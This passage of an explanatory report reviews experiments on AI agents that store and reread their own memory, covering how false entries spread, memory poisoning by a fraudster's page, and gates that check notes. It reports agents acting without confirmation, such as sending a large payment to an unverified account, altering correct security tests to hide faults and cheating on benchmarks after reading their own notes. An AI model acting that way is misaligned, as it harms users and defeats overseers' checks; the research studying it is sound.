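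Chen and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain the early decision or the spread of outcomes. Their results are based on the measured copy function and don't require the equation.

### Two outcomes instead of an average

The full test had 220 runs, with five models and 44 topics each. The false share ended at or below 31% in 39 runs, which averaged 16%, and above 51% in 173 runs, which averaged 95%. Only eight runs ended in between.

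The average false share over all 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it, so averages can mislead anyone comparing memory systems. A new design that lowers the average from 80% to 60% may have fixed a few bad stores completely and left most as bad as before. A firm with one purchasing agent gets only one of these outcomes, which will probably be far from the average.

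The split into two groups depends on agents copying more as they read more false entries, as the argument's third premise states. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the model with a rule that wrote a falsehood 30% of the time, whatever it read. More than a third of those runs ended between the two groups, so the split does not arise just from there being two main answers, one true and one false.

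The topic accounted for about 58% of the variation in final false share, compared with 6% for the choice of model. Differences between topics also affected predictions based on the copy function. When Chen and colleagues measured the function on only three topics, a simulation predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end in capture, but 68% did. When they measured it on 22 topics and tested it on 22 others, the average error fell to 7 or 8 percentage points.

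When Gemma started with only one false entry among ten, 10 of 20 runs still ended in capture, so starting with a mostly correct store did not guarantee safety in this test. The copy rates in the table don't seem to explain this result. In the stores that began mostly false, Gemma repeated a lone false entry among eight only 3% of the time. The copy rate probably depends on something besides the fraction of false entries, such as the topic or how the store developed.

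### Real facts and larger models

A model has no knowledge of its own against which to check an invented revenue figure in the store. To see whether the results held for facts that models may know, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 capitals from Wikidata and used another real capital as the false answer.

They derived a simple threshold for whether a rare falsehood should spread. When $f$ is small, a read of eight entries contains a false one with probability of about $8f$, and the agent repeats it with probability $\gamma(1/8)$. The chance of a false write is therefore about $8f\,\gamma(1/8)$, which exceeds $f$ when

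$$\gamma(1/8) > \frac{1}{8}$$

If an agent repeats a lone false entry more than one time in eight, the share of false entries in its memory should grow. In stores that started with one false entry in ten, this rule correctly predicted whether the share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Nearly all these stores became cleaner, with only about 19 runs ending in capture, so a rule that always predicted a fall might have been right as many as 341 times. Each prediction also used the copying rate from the same run, so nobody could have made it in advance. The result supports the threshold, but it isn't evidence that real stores usually fill up with errors. The capture rates point the other way:

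| Test | False entries at the start | Runs captured |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, five small models | 90% | 79% |
| Invented facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Invented facts, GPT-4o | 90% | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Real capitals, one false answer | 90% | 17% |
| Real capitals, three different false answers | 90% | 7% |
| Real capitals, one false answer | 10% | 5% |

A model's own knowledge helps correct errors. When all eight entries were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. For invented facts, the rate was 100%.

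Chen and colleagues expected fewer than half the runs with the two larger models to end in capture, but 85% did. They call these models frontier scale, although both are now well behind the strongest ones. Greater ability may not help much, because a model that sees eight entries with the same revenue figure, and has no other information, has little basis for giving a different one. Alder's payment terms are like the invented facts in that no model learned them in training. The purchasing agent might have a signed contract to check, but the models in the experiment had no such document.

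### The truth is often still in the store

A memory store can still hold the right answer when an agent gives a wrong one. Chen and colleagues tested four models on stores that were 90% false. The models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time with a single random read, but when they made eight separate reads, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. Across all stores that were at least half false, making eight reads instead of one raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by an average of 38 percentage points.

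They conclude that contamination makes an agent less consistent without destroying information. This is true of a store that never deletes entries, and it helps someone repairing the store by hand. It helps the agent less, because if seven reads give 90 days and one gives 30, the agent can't tell which is right without looking outside its memory. The agent also becomes less likely to find the truth as false entries build up. With one true entry among 160, a random read of eight entries includes it only 5% of the time.

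### Random retrieval and ranked retrieval

Most real memory systems retrieve by similarity, so Chen and colleagues also ran the test with embedding similarity instead of a random draw. In stores that started mostly clean, the capture rate fell from 0.533 to 0.033. In stores that started mostly false, it rose from 0.900 (0.933 in the paper's results table) to 1.000.

A likely reason is that ranked search keeps returning the same evidence to the agent. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight entries on all 59 consecutive steps, while random retrieval never did. The ranking also couldn't favour true entries over false ones, since they differ by only one digit. Two other ranking methods, which compared words or short strings of characters, had the same problem.

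Chen and colleagues proposed that the loss of variation in what the agent reads was responsible, and tested this by fixing some of the eight entries and drawing the rest at random. With 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 entries fixed, the capture rate was 45%, 35%, 15%, 20% and 0%. They had required in advance that the rate fall at every step, so they count their explanation as unsupported. But the one rise, from 15% to 20%, was a difference of a single run out of 20, and the overall trend fits the explanation fairly well.

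Ranked retrieval tends to push a store further towards whichever answer is already more common in it. For a firm whose records are mostly accurate, this makes the loop much less worrying than the random version suggests. But the search returns entries on one subject, so accuracy among those entries matters more than accuracy across the whole store. The purchasing agent's store could be 99% accurate overall and still hold three entries with the fraudster's account number and only one with Alder's.

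### Stores that overwrite old entries

The ceiling of 159/160 exists only because the store never removes entries. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a memory that replaces old entries with new ones. For each task, it keeps at most four records: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failure that has proved most useful, and the latest failure.

Their analysis gives a limit on how many places hold a bad record in the long run. Let $a$ be the highest chance that a good record turns bad at one update, and $b$ the lowest chance that a bad one gives way to a good one. If $p$ is the probability that a place holds a bad record, then after the next update it is at most $(1-b)p + a(1-p)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives the long-run limit:

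$$p \le \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ were 5% and $b$ were 20%, at most 20% of the places would be bad on average, and a bad record would last no more than five updates on average. These numbers are illustrative, since Yang and colleagues haven't measured either rate. They call a record bad if it gets credit for a success it didn't help cause, because the agent happened to retrieve it along with useful ones. This is different from the record being false.

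The formula uses a fixed minimum repair rate, and Chen and colleagues' results are relevant to that rate. If an agent copies more as its memory gets worse, repair becomes least likely when it is most needed. The limit still holds, but $b$ may be so small that the limit is close to 100%. Overwriting can also delete the last true entry, which can't happen in a store that only adds entries.

Yang and colleagues tested their system, which replaces memory entries, by blanking the key content of 10% of the first round's memories. The system removed most of the blanks within three rounds. After ten rounds, blank entries made up 0.15% of its memory, compared with 1.02% for MemRL, which keeps adding entries. When an agent using MemRL read a blank entry, it tended to write another with the same blank, a pattern that *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls reproduction.

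A blank is probably easier to displace than a plausible falsehood, though. Software also checked the result of each computer-operation task, so outside correction came quickly. A wrong payment term that causes no visible failure for weeks wouldn't be displaced in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that most deployed stores fall between the two designs, keeping everything but reading only from a limited window. Neither team has tested such a store.

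### How this differs from model collapse

Self-ingestion resembles model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes as the gradual loss of performance when developers repeatedly train a generative model on its own outputs. The standard toy example is to estimate a bell curve's mean and variance from a sample, draw a new sample from the estimated curve, and repeat. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the variance shrinks towards zero until the curve is a single point. With 100 samples per round and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, or about 63% over 100 rounds.

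In training, the outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes two methods. Under "Replace", each round uses only the newest generated data, and the model can get worse without limit. Under "Accumulate", each round adds generated data to all the earlier data. *Position* (2025) argues that full replacement is unrealistic because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model, and cites proofs that the error stays bounded if data accumulate. This is still disputed, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulation only delays the collapse.

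Chen and colleagues' store keeps every entry, but it still fills with falsehoods. They point out that training averages over all the data, so the real data continues to have an effect. An agent reads only a few entries at a time and can easily miss the true ones. Keeping good data therefore protects a memory store less than it protects a training set, unless retrieval reliably finds that data.

The damage also differs from model collapse, which changes the model's parameters and makes its outputs less varied. In the memory loop, the parameters stay the same and the agent settles on one wrong answer, such as 90 days for Alder. The firm can fix that by correcting the store, without retraining the model. But if a developer later used the agent's notes as training data, the error could get into the parameters too.

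## What experiments show about agents that learn from their own records

The tests with invented revenue figures cover only one step, in which a model answers a question from a handful of entries. Agents that carry out longer tasks also store records of what they did and the lessons they drew from it. Several teams have tested whether such agents improve or get worse as they read their own records, and the results depend heavily on what the agents store. Agents with self-written memory usually do better than agents without it. But in one set of tests, agents that stored every run, right or wrong, did worse than agents that never added an entry.

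### Agents imitate their past runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies types of attack from network traffic. Each memory entry pairs a past task with what the agent did. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four similar entries and uses them as worked examples. The agents started with 100 or 180 entries and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

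The team compared the success rates of four rules for adding entries:

| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule stands in for a human reviewer, but the software looked up the answer in the dataset, which the purchasing agent couldn't do. A language-model judge is easier to obtain. It nearly doubled accuracy on patient records, but the driving agent performed worse with it than with no additions to its memory.

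Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output usually resembles the stored output too, much as the copy function describes for facts. To test how wrong stored outputs affect performance, they reran the driving agent with the same retrieved entries but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better at first with the corrected entries under every rule. The gap then widened under the "add every run" and language-model rules. It closed under the strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

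The initial gap is good evidence that errors in entries cause errors in behaviour, because nothing else differed. The widening of the gap is weaker evidence that errors multiply, because retrieved entries resemble the new task more closely as a store grows. Corrected entries would therefore become more useful even if the share of bad ones stayed the same.

Deleting entries helped when the system correctly identified the bad ones. With the strict check, deleting entries that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the language-model judge decided which results were poor, the same method lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deleting rarely used entries was safer. With the strict check, it shrank the three stores by 60% to 83%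 and lowered success by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Influencing behaviour and creating new entries

An error in a stored rule is reproduced only if the rule affects what the agent does, the agent stores a record of that run, and the rule appears again in a later summary of that record. Deleting the original rule would then leave the record and the new rule in place.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested agents on household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, all simulated in text, with three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After every round, the team froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the final success rates were:

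| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of its runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from its runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, agents that stored rules beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations. Individual results varied much more than the averages suggest. ExpeL, an earlier method that stores insights from past runs, raised one model's success rate on household tasks from 70% to 88% and lowered another's from 29% to 7%.

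The last row shows the team's own design, which they call anti-persistence. The agent keeps its records and their outcomes. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or writes guidance from them, such as a plan based on successes or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses based on what worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance after the task.

The clearest test compared discarding this guidance with storing it for later tasks:

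| Model and task | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons, though by only a few points in one. This is fairly strong evidence that stored guidance did harm in these settings, but it doesn't show why. The guidance may have contained errors that the agent repeated in new guidance, or it may have suited only the task the agent wrote it for.

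The evidence for reproduction itself is much weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou break the chance of it happening in one writing step into three parts:

$$P = q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent writes a new rule from runs in which it saw a flawed one, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is also flawed, and $\eta$ is the chance that the new rule enters the store. Reducing any of the three helps, and flawed rules don't necessarily multiply even when all three are positive.

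To look for the effect, the team flagged a rule as flawed if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 points, if they came from runs exposed to a flagged rule. But hard tasks could produce this pattern without any inheritance, since the agent might keep retrieving the same rules for them and keep failing. The team reports no group sizes for this audit and describes the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

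Discarding guidance has limits as well. Bad guidance still shapes the run that the agent stores, so it can influence later runs through that record. The agent also loses any guidance worth keeping, and it is hard to tell how much that is. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before an agent stored them, success on shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the team added the screened rules to the anti-persistence agent as permanent memory, its success fell from 56% to 44%.

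### Rules that are too broad

An agent can write a harmful entry from a session in which nobody did anything wrong. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The user was talking only about the chore, but the agent wrote a note for future sessions, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

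The team then loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, in which the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of scenario.

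There are two places where this can go wrong. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original session justifies skipping confirmation, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note covers. The agent has overgeneralised in writing if the note covers situations that the session doesn't justify:

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

An agent can also overgeneralise when reading, by applying a note beyond its stated limits. A raw transcript can't be broader than the session it records, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. Agents given transcripts acted unsafely 10% to 60% of the time, less often than agents given notes in all eight comparisons for these two models, so both writing and reading contribute to the harm. A model that graded 599 of the notes rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction, but its ratings didn't consistently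 predict how dangerous a note would be, so reviewing the notes is not a sufficient check.

The same thing happened when agents took notes on repairing software tests. They first rightly repaired outdated tests and wrote down the procedure. They then met tests that were correct and had caught a real security fault. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault 82% of the time with its notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but left Claude Fable 5's almost unchanged, at 18% and 19%.

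Liang and colleagues designed the autonomy scenarios to bring out harmful effects and loaded the notes automatically. A store that retrieves by similarity might never return a note about deleting files when the purchasing agent is paying Alder. The rates are therefore better evidence of what an agent does after retrieving such a note than of how often it retrieves one. Louck's monitor would also limit the damage, since it would not accept an agent's own note as the user's authorisation of a payment.

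### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Suppose the purchasing agent's usual payment service fails once because of a passing network fault, and the agent notes that it should use a different service. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this kind of mistake in 256 artificial scenarios, each with two tools for a recurring job. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the log, the last result and one memory entry, then chose a tool for the next run.

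Across 11 models, new sessions given a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when they were instead given an irrelevant entry or a lesson written from a success. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance, and the compared sessions had the same log and the same report of the last run, so the lesson caused the difference.

Not all of these choices were clear errors. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the scenarios where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18 in the other half. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool which has just failed is still broken. There was no comparable effect when the worse tool happened to succeed. Agents then chose it in 0.4% of sessions with the lesson and 0.3% of sessions with an irrelevant entry.

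The rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Instructing the lesson writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the average rate to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, with an option to say that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Mistral Large 4 hardly improved under either instruction, staying between 15% and 18%.

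### Distorted facts

The third kind of bad entry is a plain mistake in recording a fact, like writing 90 days instead of 30 for Alder's payment terms. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations containing text and images. They changed a fact in an entry to a plausible wrong value, let the conversation and memory updates continue, and then asked about the fact. For comparison, they reordered the sentences in the same entries without changing any facts.

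| Change to the entry | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after reordering only | Wrong answers that cite the changed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible wrong value (133 cases) | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| The fact left out (130 cases) | 28% | 3% | 62% |

A wrong value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and in nearly every failure the assistant could cite a memory entry that supported its answer. Anyone who checked only whether an answer had a source in memory would have accepted those answers.

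A wrong value raised failures by 68 points when nothing else in memory held the fact, and by 10 when another entry or image still supported the right answer. So if the purchasing agent keeps m1, which gives Alder's terms as 30 days, a single mistaken summary should do much less harm than if the summary replaces m1. This test didn't cover errors that had spread to several entries.

Because Jiang and colleagues planted these errors, the 43 points don't measure how often agents make them. A smaller model's natural failures provide some evidence of that. Of the 394 wrong answers that they could trace to a source, 18% began when the system wrote an entry, 10% began when it updated one, 34% came from faulty retrieval, and the rest began at the answering step.

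Unless told that its answer was wrong, the assistant found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. Once told, it mostly blamed its own reasoning, because the memory entry seemed to support the answer. In a separate test on natural errors, the smaller model checked its memory after every answer and tried to repair it. This corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong.

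### When memory conflicts with what the agent sees

An agent doing a task can often see information besides its memory, so it might notice when the two conflict. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested this with web-browsing agents in *The Compliance Trap*. They wrote plausible-sounding advice that referred to real parts of the website but led to the wrong result, and showed it to the agent as a memory from earlier work.

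On 77 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, five models followed the bad advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. When they did, they completed 17% to 31% of the tasks, compared with 23% to 49% for the same tasks without memory. The drop was statistically clear for only two of the five models, and the team had picked these tasks because memory changed their outcome.

Their second test avoids that problem. It has 231 purpose-built tasks with a typical length of 15 steps, and four models:

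| Memory shown at every step | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Helpful advice | +25 to +31 |
| Bad advice | −10 to −26 |
| Advice for a different task | −3 to +1 |

In one group of these tasks, the page showed an explicit correction, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Bad advice still lowered success by 4 to 25 points. For two models on WebArena, only 7% to 15% of the runs diverted by bad advice returned to the course the agent took without memory.

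A warning to verify memories before acting made one model more cautious about all advice, good and bad. It cut the harm from bad advice by 17 points, but it also cut the benefit of good advice by 11. A better approach was to try the task without memory and use helpful memory only after a failure. On WebArena, this raised one model's success rate from 40% to 51%, while showing the same memory every time raised it to only 42%. This approach requires the agent to recognize that it failed and be able to try again. The purchasing agent can't do either once it has paid the wrong account.

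People or another model wrote the advice in these tests, so the tests show how agents use bad memory, not how often agents produce it. A preliminary test on 684 tasks used memories from the agents' own runs. These memories lowered one model's success rate by 1.9 points and raised another's by 1.7, both small effects.

### Evidence that agents can learn from their own attempts

*ReasoningBank* (2025) presents more encouraging results. It describes a memory of general strategies that an agent draws from its successes and failures, and reports that this memory consistently improved performance and reduced wasted exploration. Nakayashiki's agents used ReasoningBank's published instructions to write their lessons. The two findings are compatible, because the method can help on average even if an agent using it can still write a bad lesson after an unlucky failure.

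Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, keep whole records of past attempts instead of lessons. They also train the model to use retrieved records, which most memory systems don't do. This training substantially improved results on kinds of task the model had not practised. The gains often remained when the records were imperfect, and agents sometimes benefited from reading their own failed attempts.

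This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent's own mistakes always make it worse. However, most of the team's experiments used records from a scripted expert. In one of these, retrieval let a small model complete 84% of household tasks, compared with 30% without examples, but that shows the value of good examples more than the value of self-written ones. The agent also reads from a fixed collection of records. A failed attempt in that collection can mislead a new attempt, but the new attempt isn't stored, so it can't mislead later ones.

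### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

Some of the differences between these systems have a direct test behind them, and others are only plausible explanations:

| Difference | Direct comparison | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results before storing them | Yes, by Xiong and colleagues | The best check used answers that most agents lack |
| Deleting entries with poor results | Yes, by Xiong and colleagues | It can backfire if the judge is unreliable |
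| Keeping raw records instead of rules | Yes, by Liang and colleagues and by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou | Raw records can mislead too |
| Having other evidence for the same fact | Partly, by Jiang and colleagues | The conversation determined which facts had it |
| Labelling failed attempts as failures | No | Systems with labels differ in other ways |

Outcome feedback probably matters most. The same agents got better or worse with experience depending on which runs they stored, and the same deletion rule helped or hurt depending on who judged the results. But feedback about a single outcome isn't enough. In the tests where runs failed through bad luck, the agent knew that the run had failed and still drew the wrong conclusion.

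The most obvious explanation for why a failed attempt can be useful is that it is labelled as a failure. Experience-following suggests that an agent would copy an unlabelled failure as if it were an example, but could avoid the same steps if the failure were labelled. Ferraz and colleagues tell the agent which attempts failed when they have that information, but their agents also had special training, so their success doesn't show that labels made the difference.

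The case against abstraction is also limited. Storing rules did worse on average than storing records, but better than storing nothing. The best-performing design in that comparison still wrote rules and plans, but it wrote them for the task at hand and went back to the records each time. With this design, the purchasing agent would keep the user's actual words about deleting files and work out later whether they apply to a payment.

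A firm also cannot count on a stronger model to solve the problem. The strongest models in Nakayashiki's test ignored bad lessons completely, and Claude Fable 5's results on ImpossibleBench barely changed. But Claude Opus 4.8 cheated far more after reading its notes than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and bad advice did the most harm to the web agents that performed best without it.

The full loop, in which a stored error changes what an agent does and that change causes the agent to store the error again, remains the least tested part. Nakayashiki had each model write one lesson and read it once, and Jiang and colleagues followed planted errors within a single conversation. Xiong and colleagues studied agents that kept reading and writing over thousands of tasks, and these agents got worse when they stored everything. But none of these studies traced a particular error through the whole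 loop.

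## Deciding which of its own outputs an agent may store

Agents tend to get worse when they store every run and better when they store only the good ones, so someone has to decide what an agent may keep. There are roughly four policies. Take the purchasing agent's mistaken note that Alder's payment terms are 90 days:

| Policy | What happens to the 90-day note | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | It enters trusted memory at once | Later summaries may repeat it |
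| Store nothing self-written | The agent discards it | The agent loses its correct notes too |
| Store it apart as unverified | The agent keeps it, labelled as its own unchecked work | The agent may believe it anyway |
| Promote it after a check | It stays out of trusted memory unless it passes | The check takes time, rejects some good notes and passes some bad ones |

The OWASP guideline on re-ingestion rules out only the first policy. It bars an agent's outputs from entering trusted memory automatically, but the agent can still take notes if it keeps them separate from trusted memory or something checks them first.

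It is safer for an agent to store none of its own outputs, but this can make it less successful. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the patient-records agent succeeded more than twice as often when it added runs that had passed a strict check as when it added nothing. The policy is also hard to apply literally, because in most systems a model writes even the entries that record what the user said. For example, m1 may be the agent's shortened version of a long message in which the user explained Alder's terms. A strict ban would leave only raw messages, pages and tool results, which the agent would have to reread each time.

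The last two policies work well together, since a note must be held somewhere until it is checked. But a bad check can do more harm than no check, because people and agents will rely more on a note that has passed. *ConsistencyGate* warns that its own method can give this false assurance. How reliable a pass is depends on what the check compares the note with.

### Comparing a note with its source

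ConsistencyGate is an admission gate that asks a language model whether the source text supports a proposed entry. Given an entry $m$ and its source $c$, the model rates the support from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It does this $K$ times, and the gate admits the entry if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ge \tau$$

The recommended settings are five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. The model that wrote the entry can also rate it, but it is given the source to rate against, which is better than asking it to report its own confidence.

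The tests gave the gate equal numbers of true facts and false versions with a detail changed, such as "Germany" for "Sweden". With Qwen2.5-32B as the model, the reported rates work out to these counts:

| Test | True facts admitted | False facts admitted | False share of what was admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34% |
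| Shorter conversations (MSC) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 37% |

The gate therefore worked almost perfectly on short, clear texts and much less well on conversations. In the long conversations, it rejected 42% of the true facts, mostly because the speakers had only implied them or spread them over many turns. In the shorter conversations, it admitted more than half of the false facts. The best of the four models on the long conversations, Llama 3.3 70B, admitted 34 true facts and 8 false ones.

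Asking the model for more ratings adds little. On the artificial texts, going from one rating to ten lowered the false share only from 6.9% to 5.6%. A model that misreads a source once will probably misread it the same way again. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 helped more, cutting the false share from 5.5% to 1.2%.

A gate like this should catch the 90-day note if it compares the note with the user's message. But it would pass m3, because m3 accurately restates the fraudster's web page.

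### Comparing a note with the rest of the store

In the artificial test, unlike the two conversation tests, the gate looked for support in the agent's own memory, where the experimenters had already put the correct version of every fact. A working agent's memory may not contain the correct version. If the purchasing agent's gate searched the store and found eight notes giving 90 days, those notes would support approving a ninth.

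Chen and colleagues tested a cruder gate in their stores of invented facts, to which the agent adds its own answers. The gate stored an answer only if the answer agreed with most of the eight entries the agent had just read. For all five models, the gate helped or made no difference in stores that started 10% false, and did harm or made no difference in stores that started 90% false.

Counting explains both results. A store with nine false entries out of ten has only one true entry, so any eight entries include at least seven false ones. The gate can therefore admit only the falsehood. With one false entry out of ten, it can admit only the truth.

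The gate removed the models' ability to correct the store. Without it, models sometimes wrote the truth despite reading mostly false entries, and a few such writes could correct the store. In a follow-up with three models, the average final share of false entries was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and just over 99% for all three with it.

This result is about majority voting and doesn't carry over to every gate. Chen and colleagues say their gate is weaker than any in actual use, and they don't extend the finding to better ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement with existing memory as verification. The purchasing agent's store has three entries with the fraudster's account number, so a majority rule would reject the real one.

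Another experiment replaced one of the eight retrieved entries with the agent's own previous answer. In stores where most entries were false, one of the five models did worse with this change and the other four did about the same.

### Asking other models

A second model might catch an error that the first would repeat. Zhu and colleagues developed a method for this, called Execute-Distill-Verify, to counter what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap. A stored lesson counts as a trap if two things are true:

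- The agent did something wrong during the task, as shown by the task's rules or by feedback.
- The lesson recommends or justifies that same mistake.

The term "trap" excludes accurate records of failures and errors that first appear when a model writes the lesson. The 90-day note is therefore a false entry but not a trap, because the agent introduced the error while summarising. The note would be closer to a trap if the agent had paid an invoice late and then stored the advice that late payment is fine.

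The method has three stages:

1. **Execute.** Two different models each attempt the same task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill.** A third model compares the four attempts with the rules and the feedback from tools. It picks the strongest attempt, putting compliance with the rules ahead of accuracy and speed, and proposes lessons along with the conditions in which they apply.
3. **Verify.** The two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately, using the same evidence. The system stores a lesson only if both approve.

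Zhu and colleagues tested this mainly on $\tau^2$-bench, where an agent handles simulated customer-service requests under a company's rules. Human annotators read the lessons stored from retail tasks that had at least one failed attempt. They classed as traps 22% of the lessons produced by an agent reflecting on a single attempt of its own, 11% of those produced by a single model comparing four attempts, and 5% of those produced by the full method. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons, so it's hard to tell how precise these rates are.

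The reviewers also judged a fixed set of proposed lessons that annotators had already marked right or wrong. The reported rates imply the following for every 100 lessons:

| Reviewers' votes | Right lessons | Wrong lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 66 | 2 |
| They disagree | 11 | 10 |
| Both reject | 3 | 8 |

Requiring both votes cut the wrong lessons from 20 to about 2, but it also discarded 14 right ones. Individually, the reviewers passed 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons. If their mistakes were independent, both would pass about 13% of them, and the actual figure was 12%. This result shows no sign that the two models tended to miss the same errors, which is encouraging for using different models.

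A gate could also send the lessons on which the reviewers disagree to a person instead of rejecting them. Judging by the middle row, that person would have to read about 21 of every 100 lessons, and slightly more than half of those would be worth keeping. This workload may be reasonable for a small firm but not for one whose agents propose thousands of lessons a day.

Whether review makes the agent better at its job is less clear. On the retail tasks, using the same model to solve tasks each time, success rates were:

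| How the lessons were made | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 82.2% |
| One attempt, with the agent storing its own lessons | 82.9% |
| Four attempts by one model | 84.9% |
| Four attempts by different models | 85.9% |
| Full method without the review | 87.1% |
| Full method with one model in every role | 86.6% to 87.1% |
| Full method | 88.6% |

The full method gained 5.7 percentage points over simple self-reflection, and the review accounts for 1.5 of them. Most of the gain seems to come from having a separate model compare several attempts. Adding a similar two-vote review to a version of *ReasoningBank* that compares four attempts by one model raised its score by only 0.4 points, to 86.4%. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance. Building the memory took 85% more tokens than self-reflection.

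These figures are for tasks the models had already attempted while building the memory. On new tasks, averaged over the airline, retail and telecom parts of the benchmark, the full method scored 85.1%. An agent that stored its own lessons from single attempts scored 76.5%, practically the same as an agent with no memory (76.4%).

Zhu and colleagues also picked new retail tasks for which the search returned a known trap. With the trap in place, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 runs. Removing the trap lowered the rate to 30%, and correcting the trap lowered it to 20%. So, at least in cases like these, a gate that can correct a lesson may be more useful than one that can only reject it.

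A panel of models can still agree on something false. The reviewers reread the existing evidence instead of running the task again, and they may defend a misunderstanding they formed during their own attempts. Two models that compared m3 with the fraudster's page would both approve m3 without learning anything about Alder's real bank account.

### Checking against something outside

Grounding adds information that has been checked against something other than the agent's memory and outputs. For Alder's payment terms, that could be the signed contract, and for the account number, a phone call to Alder on a number the firm already had. For software the agent writes, it could be a test that runs the code.

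Each of these checks settles a narrower question than it may seem to:

- **A test** shows that the code worked on the cases tested. If the agent then writes "always fix this kind of fault by changing the timeout", the test has checked the fix but not the word "always".
- **A tool result** shows what the tool did. Zhu and colleagues point out that a tool's acceptance of an action doesn't show that the action followed the rules. A bank that accepts a transfer to the fraudster hasn't confirmed that the account is Alder's.
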